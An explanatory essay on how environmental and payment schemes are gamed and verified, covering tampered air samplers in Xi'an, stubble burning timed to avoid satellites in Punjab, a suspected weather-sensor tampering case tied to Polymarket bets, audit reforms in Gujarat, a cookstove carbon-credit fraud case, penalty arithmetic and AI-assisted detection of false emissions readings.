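Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) counts 28 such interventions in February and early March. Investigators found ten cotton face masks in Li's office, five of them cut into pieces. Li testified that the head of the district's environmental bureau, He Limin, had ordered the staff "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". He Limin said he had only acquiesced.

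The hourly PM10 figures, in micrograms per cubic metre, show how crude the method was:

| Time | Chang'an station | Average of nearby stations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 p.m. | 361 | 316 |
| 5 March, 10 p.m. | 213 | 361 |
| 6 March, 4 p.m. | 188 | 318 |
| 6 March, 5 p.m. | 426 | 310 |
| 6 March, 7 p.m. | 309 | 304 |

At 10 p.m. on 5 March, and again at 4 p.m. the next day, the station's figure was 41% below the average of neighbouring stations. It then more than doubled in an hour while theirs barely changed, probably because somebody had pulled the cotton out.

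The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures during an audit on 5 March. Two of Li's subordinates went back on 7 and 9 March to delete surveillance footage, but it was too late. The station's PM10 figures had been going wrong since 18 February, so the audit also came too late to stop false readings from appearing live online. The false readings also went into the environment ministry's ranking of 74 cities.

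Officials in another Xi'an district, Yanliang, did the same thing. The man in charge of its stations carried two samplers to a spot the security cameras didn't cover and put cotton balls in them. Two days later the site recorded about 15 micrograms of PM2.5 (the finer particles) per cubic metre, less than a quarter of the level at other sites in the district, and ministry staff in Beijing noticed the gap.

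In June 2017 courts sentenced seven people from the two districts to between 15 and 22 months in prison. The crime in the Chang'an case was disrupting a computer system. The court reasoned that the sampler was part of an automated data-processing system, so blocking it with cotton disrupted the system as much as changing its software would have.

The sentences did not stop officials in Linfen, a coal city in neighbouring Shanxi province. According to Shanghai Daily's *Shanxi city clears the air over pollution*, people there interfered with the city's six stations nearly 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018, continuing for nine months after the Xi'an verdict. Courts convicted sixteen people in May 2018. The environment ministry uncovered the scheme, but Shanghai Daily does not explain how.

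Comparing a station with its neighbours worked in Xi'an because nobody had tampered with the neighbouring stations and the cotton filtered out so much of the pollution. In Linfen the same people were interfering with every station in the city, so a comparison within the city would have been less reliable. A thinner plug would also be harder to notice. The Chang'an station read 14% above its neighbours at 7 p.m. on 5 March, so a 10% cut could pass for ordinary variation in any single hour. Over several months, it would show up as a lasting drop in the station's average relative to its neighbours'.

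A comparison can't detect when officials clean the air only around the inlet. If a city parks a water-spraying truck beside each station, every sampler works properly and every reading is correct. The remedy is to measure where the city doesn't expect it, for instance with a portable monitor that the ministry moves every week.

### Burning after the satellites have passed

Farmers in the Indian states of Punjab and Haryana harvest rice in autumn and soon afterwards have to sow wheat. Many burn the leftover stalks, or stubble, and the smoke drifts towards Delhi. A court banned the practice in 2015 and set fines of 2,500 to 15,000 rupees, depending on how much land a farmer has.

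India's official system uses satellites in polar orbits to count fires. These satellites pass over a given place at about the same local time each day, which makes their images comparable but their timing predictable. PTI's *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana* (2025) reports an analysis by iFOREST, an Indian environmental research group. The system's satellites observe India only between 10:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. The share of large farm fires in Punjab that occurred after 3 p.m. rose from 3% in 2021 to more than 90% in 2024 and 2025.

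Two other groups found the same shift. Atmospheric scientist Hiren Jethva used a South Korean satellite that collects data every ten minutes and found that most fires used to start between 1 and 2 p.m. but now occur between 4 and 6 p.m., according to NASA. Scientists at India's space agency used the same satellite instrument as iFOREST and put the peak at 1:30 p.m. in 2020 and 5 p.m. in 2024, according to The Tribune's *Farmers shift stubble-burning time to dodge satellite tracking*.

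All three groups tracked the timing with geostationary satellites, which orbit at the same rate as the Earth turns and so stay above the same spot all day. They are much further away than polar satellites and can't pick out small fires as well. The trend in burning depends heavily on the instrument:

| Instrument | What it records | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| VIIRS, polar orbit | Fires burning as the satellite passes | Down by 18,883 fires a year, 2020–2024 |
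| SEVIRI, geostationary | Fires throughout the day | Up by 43 a year, 2020–2024 |
| GEO-KOMPSAT-2A, geostationary | Fires throughout the day | 2025 above 2019, 2020 and 2024, but below 2021–2023 |
| Sentinel-2, polar orbit | Fields that have already burned | Burnt area in Punjab down 37%, 2022–2025 |

The last three rows are consistent with each other if burning rose until about 2021 or 2022 and has since fallen. The steep drop in the VIIRS counts doesn't fit that pattern.

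In December 2025 the government told Parliament that stubble burning in Punjab and Haryana was down by 90%, according to an NDTV headline that NASA cites. Burnt area fell much less, from 31,447 square kilometres in 2022 to about 20,000 in 2025 in Punjab, and by about a quarter since 2019 in Haryana. If the 90% drop is also measured from 2022, satellites now record about a sixth as many fires per square kilometre burned in Punjab as they did that year.

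The burnt-area figure for 2022 is almost as large as the whole area that Punjab plants with rice, so the mapping probably counted some fields that had not burned. But the mapping would have to be very wrong for burning to have fallen by 90%. iFOREST itself accepts that burning has declined and credits farmers with clearing their fields in other ways.

The space agency's scientists wrote that farmers changed their hours to avoid detection, but the satellite data show only when the fires burned and can't establish the motive. Avoidance is the most likely explanation, given the fines and how quickly the change happened in Punjab. It is less certain for Haryana, where most large fires have come after 3 p.m. since 2019.

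The shift may also have made the smoke worse. According to NASA, some models suggest that evening fires cause more particles to build up overnight, because winds are weaker at night and the smoke mixes into a shallower layer of air. If so, the monitoring missed the fires and also pushed them to a more harmful time of day.

### Paying farmers not to burn

An operator that pays farmers not to burn their stubble can't rely on a midday fire count, because it would also pay those who burned at 5 p.m. *Money (Not) to Burn* (Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested such payments in a randomised trial and needed another way to check whether farmers had burned.

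The trial took place in 2019 and covered 1,668 farmers in 171 villages in Punjab. Jack and colleagues chose farmers whose equipment suggested they had burned the year before, and assigned each village at random to one of three groups:

- In 51 villages, farmers received no offer.
- In 58 villages, farmers could earn 800 or 1,600 rupees an acre, all of it after a check that they had not burned.
- In 62 villages, the total was 800 rupees an acre, but farmers received a quarter or a half of it in advance and kept that part even if they burned.

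Checkers had to arrive after the farmer had cleared the stubble and before he ploughed. If they came earlier, he could still burn the field after they left, and if they came later, ploughing would have hidden most of the ash. This window lasted only a few days and fell at a different time for each farmer, so the contract made him responsible for calling the project at least four days before sowing.

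The checkers walked onto each plot and looked for burnt straw, ash on the soil and burnt roots. They also looked for scorched weeds and branches along the edges, which a farmer might not think to clear. The team had already mapped the boundaries of every plot, so farmers could not show them a neighbour's clean field instead. A farmer lost the whole conditional payment if even one plot had been burnt.

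Although the checks were good, paying farmers entirely afterwards had no effect on burning, because those who earned the payment would have left their fields unburned anyway. Paying part in advance doubled the share of farmers who complied, which implies a rise from roughly 10% to 20%. Compliance rose even though farmers paid partly in advance had less money to lose by burning.

The reasons are probably cash and trust. Renting a baler, a machine that bundles straw for removal, cost about 1,000 rupees an acre, or 5,000 for a typical farm. Fewer than half the farmers had that much in savings, and only 7% entirely trusted non-governmental organisations. An advance helped with the rental and showed farmers that the project did pay.

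Jack and colleagues also needed to know what happened on farms that nobody had visited. They trained a machine-learning model on 681 plots whose condition they knew, using images from two sets of satellites. One passes every two or three days, so it is less likely to miss a burned field before it is ploughed. The other passes less often but records infrared light that helps to distinguish burned soil. The model classified 82% of plots correctly. By its estimate, the burning rate was 8 percentage points lower among farmers who were offered part of the money in advance than among those who received no offer.

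Most farmers offered an advance still didn't comply. Those who took the money and burned had not gamed the scheme, because the contract allowed it. Even counting those payments, preventing an acre of burning cost about 4,050 rupees ($51). The published estimate is $3,600 to $5,400 per life saved.

### One thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

In April 2026 a weather station run by Météo-France, the national weather service, recorded two sudden jumps in temperature at the largest airport in Paris. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, was using the station's readings to settle bets on the city's daily high temperature.

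Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and started to fall. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped abruptly. The temperature had also jumped by about 4°C on the evening of 6 April. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual volume.

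NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 on a high temperature for 15 April and made a $21,398 profit, which implies a market probability of about 1 in 180. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual stake, and no other station in the area recorded the spike. The trader later deleted the account. Reports of the winnings on 6 April vary. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) gives $14,000 for one user, while Euronews (2026) gives almost €30,000.

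Météo-France inspected the station and complained to the airport police that somebody had tampered with an automated data-processing system, much the same offence as in Xi'an. It told DL News that it based the complaint on sensor data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". This evidence makes tampering very likely, though the weather service has not said what it found. The popular theory that somebody used a battery-powered hairdryer began as speculation on internet forums. Nobody has shown publicly that the people who won the bets heated the sensor.

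The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to the national office against cybercrime. In July the French gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling. Its announcement, *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), cites the weather bets but says only that sensors "may have been hacked". The regulator also complained that Polymarket did not check its users' identities. In August the company said it had challenged the block in court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026).

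Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, reported both spikes to Météo-France. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali also reported them. His company certifies insurance that pays out automatically when a weather reading crosses a threshold. Operators can encourage such scrutiny by publishing their readings promptly, because people who lose money from a false reading have a reason to check.

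Polymarket responded by switching to the sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, so the bets still depended on one instrument. It would have been better to use the average temperature over 24 hours instead of the daily maximum, which is unusually easy to manipulate because a few minutes of heat can determine it. The spike on 15 April raised the maximum by 3.1°C, but even a reading that stayed 5°C too high for half an hour would have raised the average by only 0.1°C. Using the median of the maximums at three stations would also have helped, because a cheater would have had to heat two of them.

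### Adding an instrument with a different weakness

More instruments help only if the same trick doesn't defeat them all. A second polar satellite that passes at 1:30 p.m. adds little to the first, because a farmer who burns at 5 p.m. avoids both. A geostationary satellite covers the late afternoon, though it may miss a small fire. Burnt-area mapping can detect small fires afterwards, unless clouds hide the field until the farmer has ploughed. To escape all three, a farmer has to burn late, burn little at a time and plough at once in cloudy weather, which is much more trouble than waiting until the afternoon.

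Each extra instrument also adds its own errors, so refusing payment whenever any one instrument indicated a fire would cause more honest farmers to lose money. The model in the Punjab trial misclassified 18% of plots, which is tolerable for estimating an average over hundreds of farms but not for deciding what one farmer gets. It is safer to use the satellite to pick out suspicious plots and then send somebody to look for ash.

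### Making the timing unpredictable

Scheme operators can't reschedule a satellite, but they can vary when inspectors, drones or portable monitors arrive. Suppose a farmer can burn a field in any one of eight hours, and an inspector checks one of those hours at random. The farmer has a one in eight chance of being caught, whichever hour he picks. If the inspector always came at the same hour, a farmer who knew the schedule could avoid being caught by burning at a different hour.

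A one-in-eight chance of being caught may still be too low. A typical farmer in the Punjab trial would save about 5,000 rupees by burning instead of renting a baler. With the maximum fine of 15,000 rupees, the expected penalty is only 1,875 rupees. The chance would have to exceed one in three to outweigh the savings, even if officials always collected the fine, and in Punjab they don't. Random timing therefore works best alongside a large penalty or a method that can detect the fire hours or days later.

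### Measuring what the event leaves behind

A fire may last less than an hour, but the ash stays until the farmer ploughs. Checking for ash gives the inspector several days to find evidence, and burning in the evening no longer helps the farmer avoid detection. The scheme's operator has to consider both how long a trace lasts and how much it costs to remove. The weakness of ash is that farmers can remove it at no extra cost, since they plough anyway.

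The Punjab trial dealt with this by making farmers prove that they had not burned. When an official needs evidence of a fire to impose a fine, a farmer can avoid the fine by ploughing early. Under the trial's contract, a farmer who ploughed before the inspector's visit lost the conditional payment. The rule also penalised honest farmers who forgot to call for a visit or had to sow early, and Jack and colleagues acknowledge that it may have reduced compliance. An operator could soften the rule by sending reminders, as the project did, and by accepting a clear satellite image taken between clearing and ploughing when an inspector can't get there in time.

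## Choosing, paying and auditing those who check

The people who looked for ash in the Punjab trial worked for the researchers, so a farmer who failed the check could not replace them with someone more lenient. In many schemes participants can do that, because the plant or project developer picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year.

Suppose two auditors compete for a plant that pollutes more than the law allows. One takes measurements and reports the violation, while the other skips most of the measurements and reports that the plant complies. The second auditor is cheaper and causes no trouble, so the plant hires it again. Even without bribes, after a few years most of the auditors who still have clients are the ones who report compliance. This may help explain why the auditor of the Russian HFC-23 plants did not object when the plants reported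 burning more gas than they had generated.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, heavily polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system worked when plants hired their own auditors. Under the rules, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But the plant also chose the next auditor, so rotation did not reduce auditors' incentive to be lenient.

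Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the required visits and laboratory tests cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. So many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, it changed the system in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
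2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced return visits, called back-checks, to measure the same pollutants at the same places. They covered a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

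Under the old system, auditors falsely reported compliance 29% of the time. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from a better choice of auditors.

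A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

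Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor assigned at random can still take a bribe unless somebody might repeat the measurements. Back-checks alone do little if plants can still choose auditors known for leniency. And an honest auditor can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost. The researchers also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

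The flat fee was 21,000 rupees (roughly $400 at the time) more than plants usually paid, and the back-checks cost extra. That is cheap when a large payment depends on the audit, but it could use up most of a household's reward. Under this system, plants also still knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day.

Gujarat began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment. But a legal critique, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, warns that gaps in the rules on who has authority and what the public can see could undermine the auditors' credibility.

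### Chinese cities and the firms that ran their stations

When a central pool pays for a check, the participant doesn't pay the checker for it, but may still be able to pay the checker for something else.

In 2016 China's environment ministry took nearly all state-controlled air monitoring stations away from city governments, some of which had interfered with the readings. It hired six outside firms to run them. The ministry paid the full cost and gave each firm two groups of cities spread over several provinces, so that no firm would grow close to local officials. But all six firms also sold monitoring equipment, and the ministry did not stop them from selling it to the cities whose stations they ran.

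Fisman, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus gave these firms between 2015 and 2018. For each city, they compared the firm that ran its stations with the other five, before and after the change. This comparison controls for a city buying more equipment from all six firms after 2016, and for a firm getting better at selling and winning more contracts in every city.

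Instead, cities turned to their own station operators. The chance that a city gave its operator a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other firms, from a base of 12.5%. The gap appeared as soon as the new system began, and not before. The increase came from cities whose party secretary, the top local official, was 57 or younger at the 2018 national congress and so still eligible for promotion.

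After a city signed a contract with its operator, the pollution recorded at its stations fell by 3.3% to 5%, but satellite estimates for the air around the same stations showed no significant change. About 13% of cities signed such contracts. By a rough calculation, these contracts explain 19% of the national fall in reported PM2.5 over the year from November 2017.

Fisman and colleagues also looked at fines and other penalties for air pollution. They compared factories within 15 kilometres of a station, which could affect its readings, with factories 30 to 45 kilometres away, which almost certainly couldn't. After a contract, the quarterly chance of a penalty fell by 2.2 percentage points for nearby factories relative to distant ones, a large change given that the average chance beforehand was 2.9%. But most of it came from a 1.8-point rise among the distant factories, and nearby ones were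 penalised only slightly less than before. Officials seem to have shifted their attention to smaller and cleaner factories more than they stopped punishing large ones. Penalties for water and noise pollution didn't shift this way.

None of this proves that any particular city made a deal with its operator. Satellite estimates are much less precise than ground stations and could miss a real improvement of a few percent, which seems the weakest point in the argument. Cities might also have hired their operators just because they had come to know them. Fisman and colleagues can't exclude that, but they would expect familiarity to build gradually, and the contracts jumped at once. They also don't conclude that outsourcing was a mistake, because they could not measure its overall effect on pollution.

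The obvious remedy is to forbid station operators from selling anything else to the cities they monitor, though Fisman and colleagues point out that this might put some firms off bidding. Another option would be to rotate operators frequently and at random. A city would have less reason to favour its current operator if a different firm might be running the station three months later, although each new operator would need time to learn the site.

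### The cookstove surveys

A participant that supplies the evidence a checker relies on can cheat without winning over the checker. US prosecutors say this happened at C-Quest Capital, one of the world's largest developers of cookstove carbon projects. In October 2024 they announced charges against its founder and former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and its former head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami.

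The company worked in Africa, Asia and Central America. Like many stove projects, it relied on household surveys to estimate how much fuel each stove saved and how many stoves still worked. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* that surveys in Malawi and Zambia came back in August 2021 showing only about half the expected reductions. Newcombe wrote that this was "a disaster for us", and Goswami eventually replied that the only option left was "to 'revise' the survey results". They and the chief operating officer, Jason Steele, allegedly agreed on new figures and had somebody outside the company fill in survey forms to match.

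Employees also allegedly rebuilt or repaired stoves that were missing or broken in the survey samples, then reported them as working. Small samples made this worthwhile. If a survey covers 200 homes in a project with 50,000 stoves, each repaired stove adds 250 working stoves to the reported total.

The false figures passed verification because C-Quest controlled the evidence. According to the complaint in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Kenneth Newcombe* (2024), a civil case brought by the US commodity markets regulator, the company chose the crediting method, ran the surveys and prepared the monitoring reports. It then gave the information to the outside verifiers and to the registry that issued the credits. The regulator counts the verifiers among those deceived. It also alleges that Newcombe signed statements that the data were accurate, and that he sat on the registry's board.

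Back-checks like those in Gujarat might have exposed the invented forms, because a second visit to the same households would have produced different answers. They would not have caught the repaired stoves, because the second visitor would have found them working. A verifier can catch those only by choosing the households, keeping the list secret and getting there before the company does.

Steele pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges and is cooperating. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company because it had reported the misconduct itself, dismissed those involved and agreed to cancel as many credits as it had improperly obtained. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) puts the number at about 6 million and reports that the company paid $1 million. Verra has cancelled 5 million of the company's credits, according to Keating (*Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits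 listed by C-Quest Capital*). The company filed for liquidation in February 2025 (Archer 2025, *Carbon Project Investor C-Quest Hits Ch. 7*).

The accusations against Newcombe and Goswami remain unproven, and Newcombe denies wrongdoing. In June 2024 he called the allegations part of an investor's plot to take over the company, according to Carbon Pulse's *Former CQC boss Newcombe denies wrongdoing allegations* (2024). That December a judge delayed the trial because Newcombe was having cancer treatment, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). As of August 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* showed no trial, verdict or dismissal, but it also omits the delay, so the record is incomplete.

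In a smaller case that did end in prison sentences, a Florida biodiesel company overstated its production to claim credits. When auditors asked the company about its figures, the owner and the general manager gave them false details about fuel and customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The buyers' own purchase records would have been a better source. The owner was sentenced to 18 months and the manager to 37. IRS's *Fort Pierce man sentenced to 18 months in prison* puts the fraudulent credits at more than $7 million.

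### How large a fine has to be

Checking every claim this thoroughly would cost too much, so most operators check a sample and rely on penalties to deter the rest. Suppose that a false claim earns a participant G and the operator checks a share q of claims at random. Suppose also that every check of a false claim exposes it, and that the participant then loses the payment and pays a fine F as well. On average, the participant makes:

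(1 − q) × G − q × F

The false claim loses money on average if:

F > G × (1 − q) ÷ q

| Share of claims checked | Fine needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

If 1% of claims are checked and the check exposes every false claim it examines, deterring a false claim worth €1,000 requires a fine of more than €99,000. If the check exposes only half of the false claims it examines, just 0.5% of false claims are caught, and the fine has to be more than 199 times the gain. Verifiers who look at every project may still catch very few false claims if they rely on the developer's own surveys.

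The formula describes a participant who cares only about average profit. Many people wouldn't file a false claim for any amount of money, while others ignore a small chance of being fined, however large the fine.

Prosecutors say C-Quest's extra credits were worth tens of millions of dollars. If the figure was $20 million, losing the credits and paying $1 million would deter a company that considered only the money only if its chance of getting caught was above 95%. That leaves out the threat of prison for its executives, which may well deter them more. The company also got lenient treatment because it came forward. Such leniency lowers the fine but can raise the chance of detection, since a company has little reason to confess if it will pay as much as one that waits for investigators.

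### When the operator can't fine enough

Few operators can impose a fine of 99 times the gain. The law may cap it, and many participants, like the bankrupt Rumford paper mill, couldn't pay it. With a capped fine, it helps to rearrange the formula and ask how many claims the operator has to check:

q > G ÷ (G + F)

If the maximum fine is €10,000, the operator has to check about 9% of claims worth €1,000, half of those worth €10,000 and 91% of those worth €100,000 to deter false claims. In a scheme with 900 claims of €1,000 and 100 claims of €10,000, the operator would need 500 checks if it checked all claims at the same rate, but about 132 if it varied the rate by size. Small claims still need some random checks, or participants will split large claims into small ones. Random checks are also needed if an AI system chooses which claims look suspicious.

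An operator can also hold back payments until it has had time to check claims. If it always holds a deposit worth four claims, and keeps the deposit when it finds a false claim, the deposit works like a fine of four times the gain. Checking a little over 20% of claims is then enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, and the operator doesn't have to take anyone to court. But this suits companies better than people who need some of the money in advance, like the farmers in the Punjab trial.

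*Clawback*, which means taking back earlier payments, can be even more powerful if one false claim leads the operator to reopen all the others. Suppose a participant files 100 false claims and the operator checks each with a probability of 1%. The chance that all 100 go unchecked is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The participant has a 63% chance of losing everything, and adding a fine of about 58% of the total gain is enough to make the fraud unprofitable. This works only if the operator can tell that the claims belong to the same owner and the money is still there to recover. A participant paid in credits may already have sold them to a buyer that has counted them against its own emissions. C-Quest's promise to cancel an equal number of credits solves this in principle, because a developer can buy replacements unless it is bankrupt.

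Exclusion costs a participant its future profits from the scheme. A company that expects to earn €50,000 a year honestly for five more years has €250,000 to lose, even if the law allows no fine. It has much less to lose if it was about to leave the scheme or can register again under another name. The threat of exclusion works particularly well on auditors when the operator assigns their work and pays them more than the job costs, because they then have a steady income to lose.

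Heavy penalties also fall on honest participants when a check goes wrong. Suppose a check wrongly rejects an honest claim 5% of the time. If the operator checks 1% of claims and fines 99 times their value, one honest claim in 2,000 costs the participant 100 times its value, including the lost payment. If the operator checks 20% and fines four times their value, one honest claim in 100 costs five times its value. The average loss is 5% of a claim's value either way, but a small farmer might survive the second penalty and not the first, which is a good reason to spend more on checks and rely less on enormous fines.

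Operators can separate correction from punishment. A claim that fails a check should at least get a second measurement before anyone pays a fine, and a participant who made an honest mistake can return the excess. Ignoring small discrepancies would also protect honest participants, but others could then overstate every claim by just under the permitted amount. Looking at many claims together is safer, because random errors tend to cancel out, which makes a steady bias easier to see.

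Gujarat's accuracy bonus worked much like this. It averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks across several pollutants, so a reading that was too high could offset one that was too low. The least accurate auditors earned 10,000 rupees less per audit than under the old flat fee, a loss they could afford if they had just been unlucky.

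## Deciding which checks an AI system can take over

An AI verifier's main advantage over a human inspector is that it can examine every claim. Under the fine formula above, an operator that checks 1% of claims needs a fine of more than 99 times the gain from a false one. If software examined every claim and exposed half of the false ones, any fine larger than the gain would be enough. But the formula assumes that all false claims are equally likely to be caught, and software tends to miss the same kinds of false claims every time. A participant who learns what it misses can keep filing such claims with little risk, so the operator still needs some random checks.

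### Finding false readings in emissions data

Many factories have a continuous emissions monitor, an instrument in the chimney that automatically sends its readings to the authorities. *Typical Problems and Intelligent Recognition of Flue Gas Continuous Emissions Monitoring* (2026), by Cao, Lu and colleagues at a monitoring centre that belongs to the Chinese oil company CNOOC, describes what software can look for in these readings. Pollution rises and falls with production, so readings that stay flat for days, or go up and down too regularly, are suspicious. Readings are also suspicious if they are consistently lower than those from other chimneys on the same site that serve the same process.

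A stronger check compares each reading with other records from the plant:

1. The software takes a past period and learns how emissions varied with fuel use, temperature, electricity use and the like.
2. For each new hour, it predicts emissions from those records.
3. It compares the prediction with the monitor's reading.
4. It flags the plant if the gap is much larger than usual or lasts too long.

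Suppose the prediction is normally within 5 milligrams per cubic metre of the monitor's reading. One week, the prediction is 80, but the monitor reads 50 for three days. The gap is six times the normal margin, so an inspector should visit. The cause may be innocent, such as water condensing in a badly heated sampling line. But with this check in place, a factory that dilutes its samples also has to falsify its electricity and fuel records to match, which makes manipulation harder.

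China is adding video to the records that can be compared. Under a regulation in force since January 2026, factories must film their major monitoring points where the rules require it and send the video to the authorities, according to Envirotech Online's *How China's 2026 environmental monitoring rules are changing the procurement of instrumentation* (2026). Cao and colleagues already list blocking the camera or turning it away among the known tricks.

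Cao and colleagues cite a case in which researchers trained neural networks on 12,086 records from a gas-fired power plant and predicted its nitrogen oxide emissions to within 0.14%. This shows that software can predict a plant's emissions accurately, but not that it can catch cheating. If a plant cheats during the training period, the software learns the false pattern as normal, so inspectors should take their own measurements during that period.

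A flag is more useful if it also triggers the collection of evidence. *Implementation of an electronic nose for real-time identification of odour emission peaks* describes a system at a wastewater plant that learned the normal range of odours and triggered an automatic gas sampler whenever the air went outside that range. The researchers built it to trace smells rather than detect fraud, but a similar system in a chimney would give inspectors a sample from the time of the suspicious readings.

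### Five suspicious factories

Chang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Detection of Environmental Violators*, tried this kind of detection on real factories, in cooperation with China's environment ministry. Their co-author Li explains in *Using AI to Identify Fraudulent Environmental Reporting* that they had 18 months of readings from more than 7,000 factories. For each factory, they calculated the share of time its data showed each of six warning signs, including abnormal levels, zeros and gaps. They then trained a model on these figures and an official list of punished violators.

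The list gave the model examples of violators but no confirmed examples of compliant factories, because most violators never get caught. If Chang and colleagues had labelled every other factory compliant, the model would have learned to classify undetected violators as compliant. They instead used *positive and unlabelled learning*, which treats the unpunished factories as a mixture of both kinds.

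The ministry inspected the five factories that the model rated most suspicious. At a large steelmaker, inspectors found a hidden break in the monitor's intake, which let in extra oxygen and diluted the pollutants. This falsification was real, unlike the false readings that researchers invent for many tests of detection software. Two other factories had replaced their monitors just before the inspection, perhaps because somebody had warned them. The fourth could not explain its readings. The fifth had recently upgraded its equipment and had cut its pollution.

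Li counts this as four successes out of five, but the inspectors confirmed only one. The test as Li describes it also had no randomly chosen factories for comparison. If one factory in ten were falsifying its data, five random visits would have a 41% chance of finding at least one of them. Since nobody reports visiting the factories that the model rated clean, the test can't measure how many cheats the model missed. Newer models can probably extract more information from the same readings, but developers still have to train them on the violators that inspectors caught, who may not resemble the rest.

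### China's inspection figures for 2025

The ministry now uses satellites, AI and data analysis on a much larger scale. According to Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026), the ministry reported that on-site checks fell by nearly 40% in 2025, while the rate at which officials detected problems rose by 10 to 25 percentage points. A ministry spokesman credited 204,000 remote inspections for the results.

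A higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that officials caught more violators. Suppose inspectors used to make 1,000 visits and found problems on 20% of them, or 200. After the cut, they make 600 visits. If the rate rises by 10 percentage points, they find problems on 180 visits, and if it rises by 25, they find problems on 270. The total also depends on the starting rate, which Caixin doesn't give.

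Officials also cut inspections as a matter of policy. JETRO's *中国生態環境法執行新政策の解説* (2026), a guide to the new policy by Japan's trade promotion agency, describes a sharp fall in inspections and penalties, particularly since 2024. In January 2025 the ministry formally adopted this gentler approach to business. If officials stopped visiting firms with good records, the detection rate would rise even without AI. The figures are consistent with AI helping inspectors choose where to go, but they don't distinguish its effect from the policy's, and they leave out violations that nobody found.

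### Checking farms from above

The European Union runs the largest test of satellite checking in a payment scheme. It pays farmers tens of billions of euros a year, mostly based on how much land they farm, and adds conditions such as mowing a field by a certain date. Since January 2023, every member state has had to monitor these payments by satellite, according to Agriland's *AMS to monitor ACRES late meadow bonus payment eligibility*.

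The software starts with the farmer's own declaration of where each field is and what grows there. Every few days it receives a new satellite image and measures the light that the field reflects. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect infrared, so a common measure of greenness is:

greenness = (infrared − red) ÷ (infrared + red)

For example, a meadow that reflects 45% of infrared light and 5% of red light scores 0.80. After mowing, it might reflect 30% and 12%, which lowers the score to 0.43. A model trained on fields with known histories learns that a sudden drop and a slow recovery usually mean mowing. If the score stays near 0.80 all summer, the software flags the field as unmown.

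Checking claims against satellite images makes some frauds much harder. The European Court of Auditors' *The Commission's response to fraud in the Common Agricultural Policy* (2022) describes a Slovak company that claimed to have paid contractors to mow its grassland. The payment agency suspected that the contracts were false and refused the claim, and a court later convicted the applicant. With satellite images, an agency can check whether anyone mowed the grass without judging the contracts.

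Other frauds don't show up in photographs. The auditors also found a Polish dairy farmer who received €17,000 for buying heifers from his father. Two days earlier, he had sold a similar number to his father, who received support under the same measure. All the animals stayed in the same cowshed. Software that compared sales records could catch these exchanges, but only if agencies gave it the records. The European Commission offers a tool called Arachne that looks for links between companies and people. Two years after its farm pilot began, seven of the EU's 76 payment agencies had uploaded data.

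Satellite checks covered only 5.7% of the area receiving direct payments at the end of 2020 and an estimated 13.1% a year later. In 2019 no agency used them to check environmental conditions, partly because satellites alone could not monitor some of those conditions, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Greater use of new imaging technologies needed in agri-monitoring, say EU Auditors* (2020). That has partly changed, and Ireland is monitoring seven actions in its agri-environment scheme by satellite this year, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *AMS checking compliance with ACRES actions* (2026).

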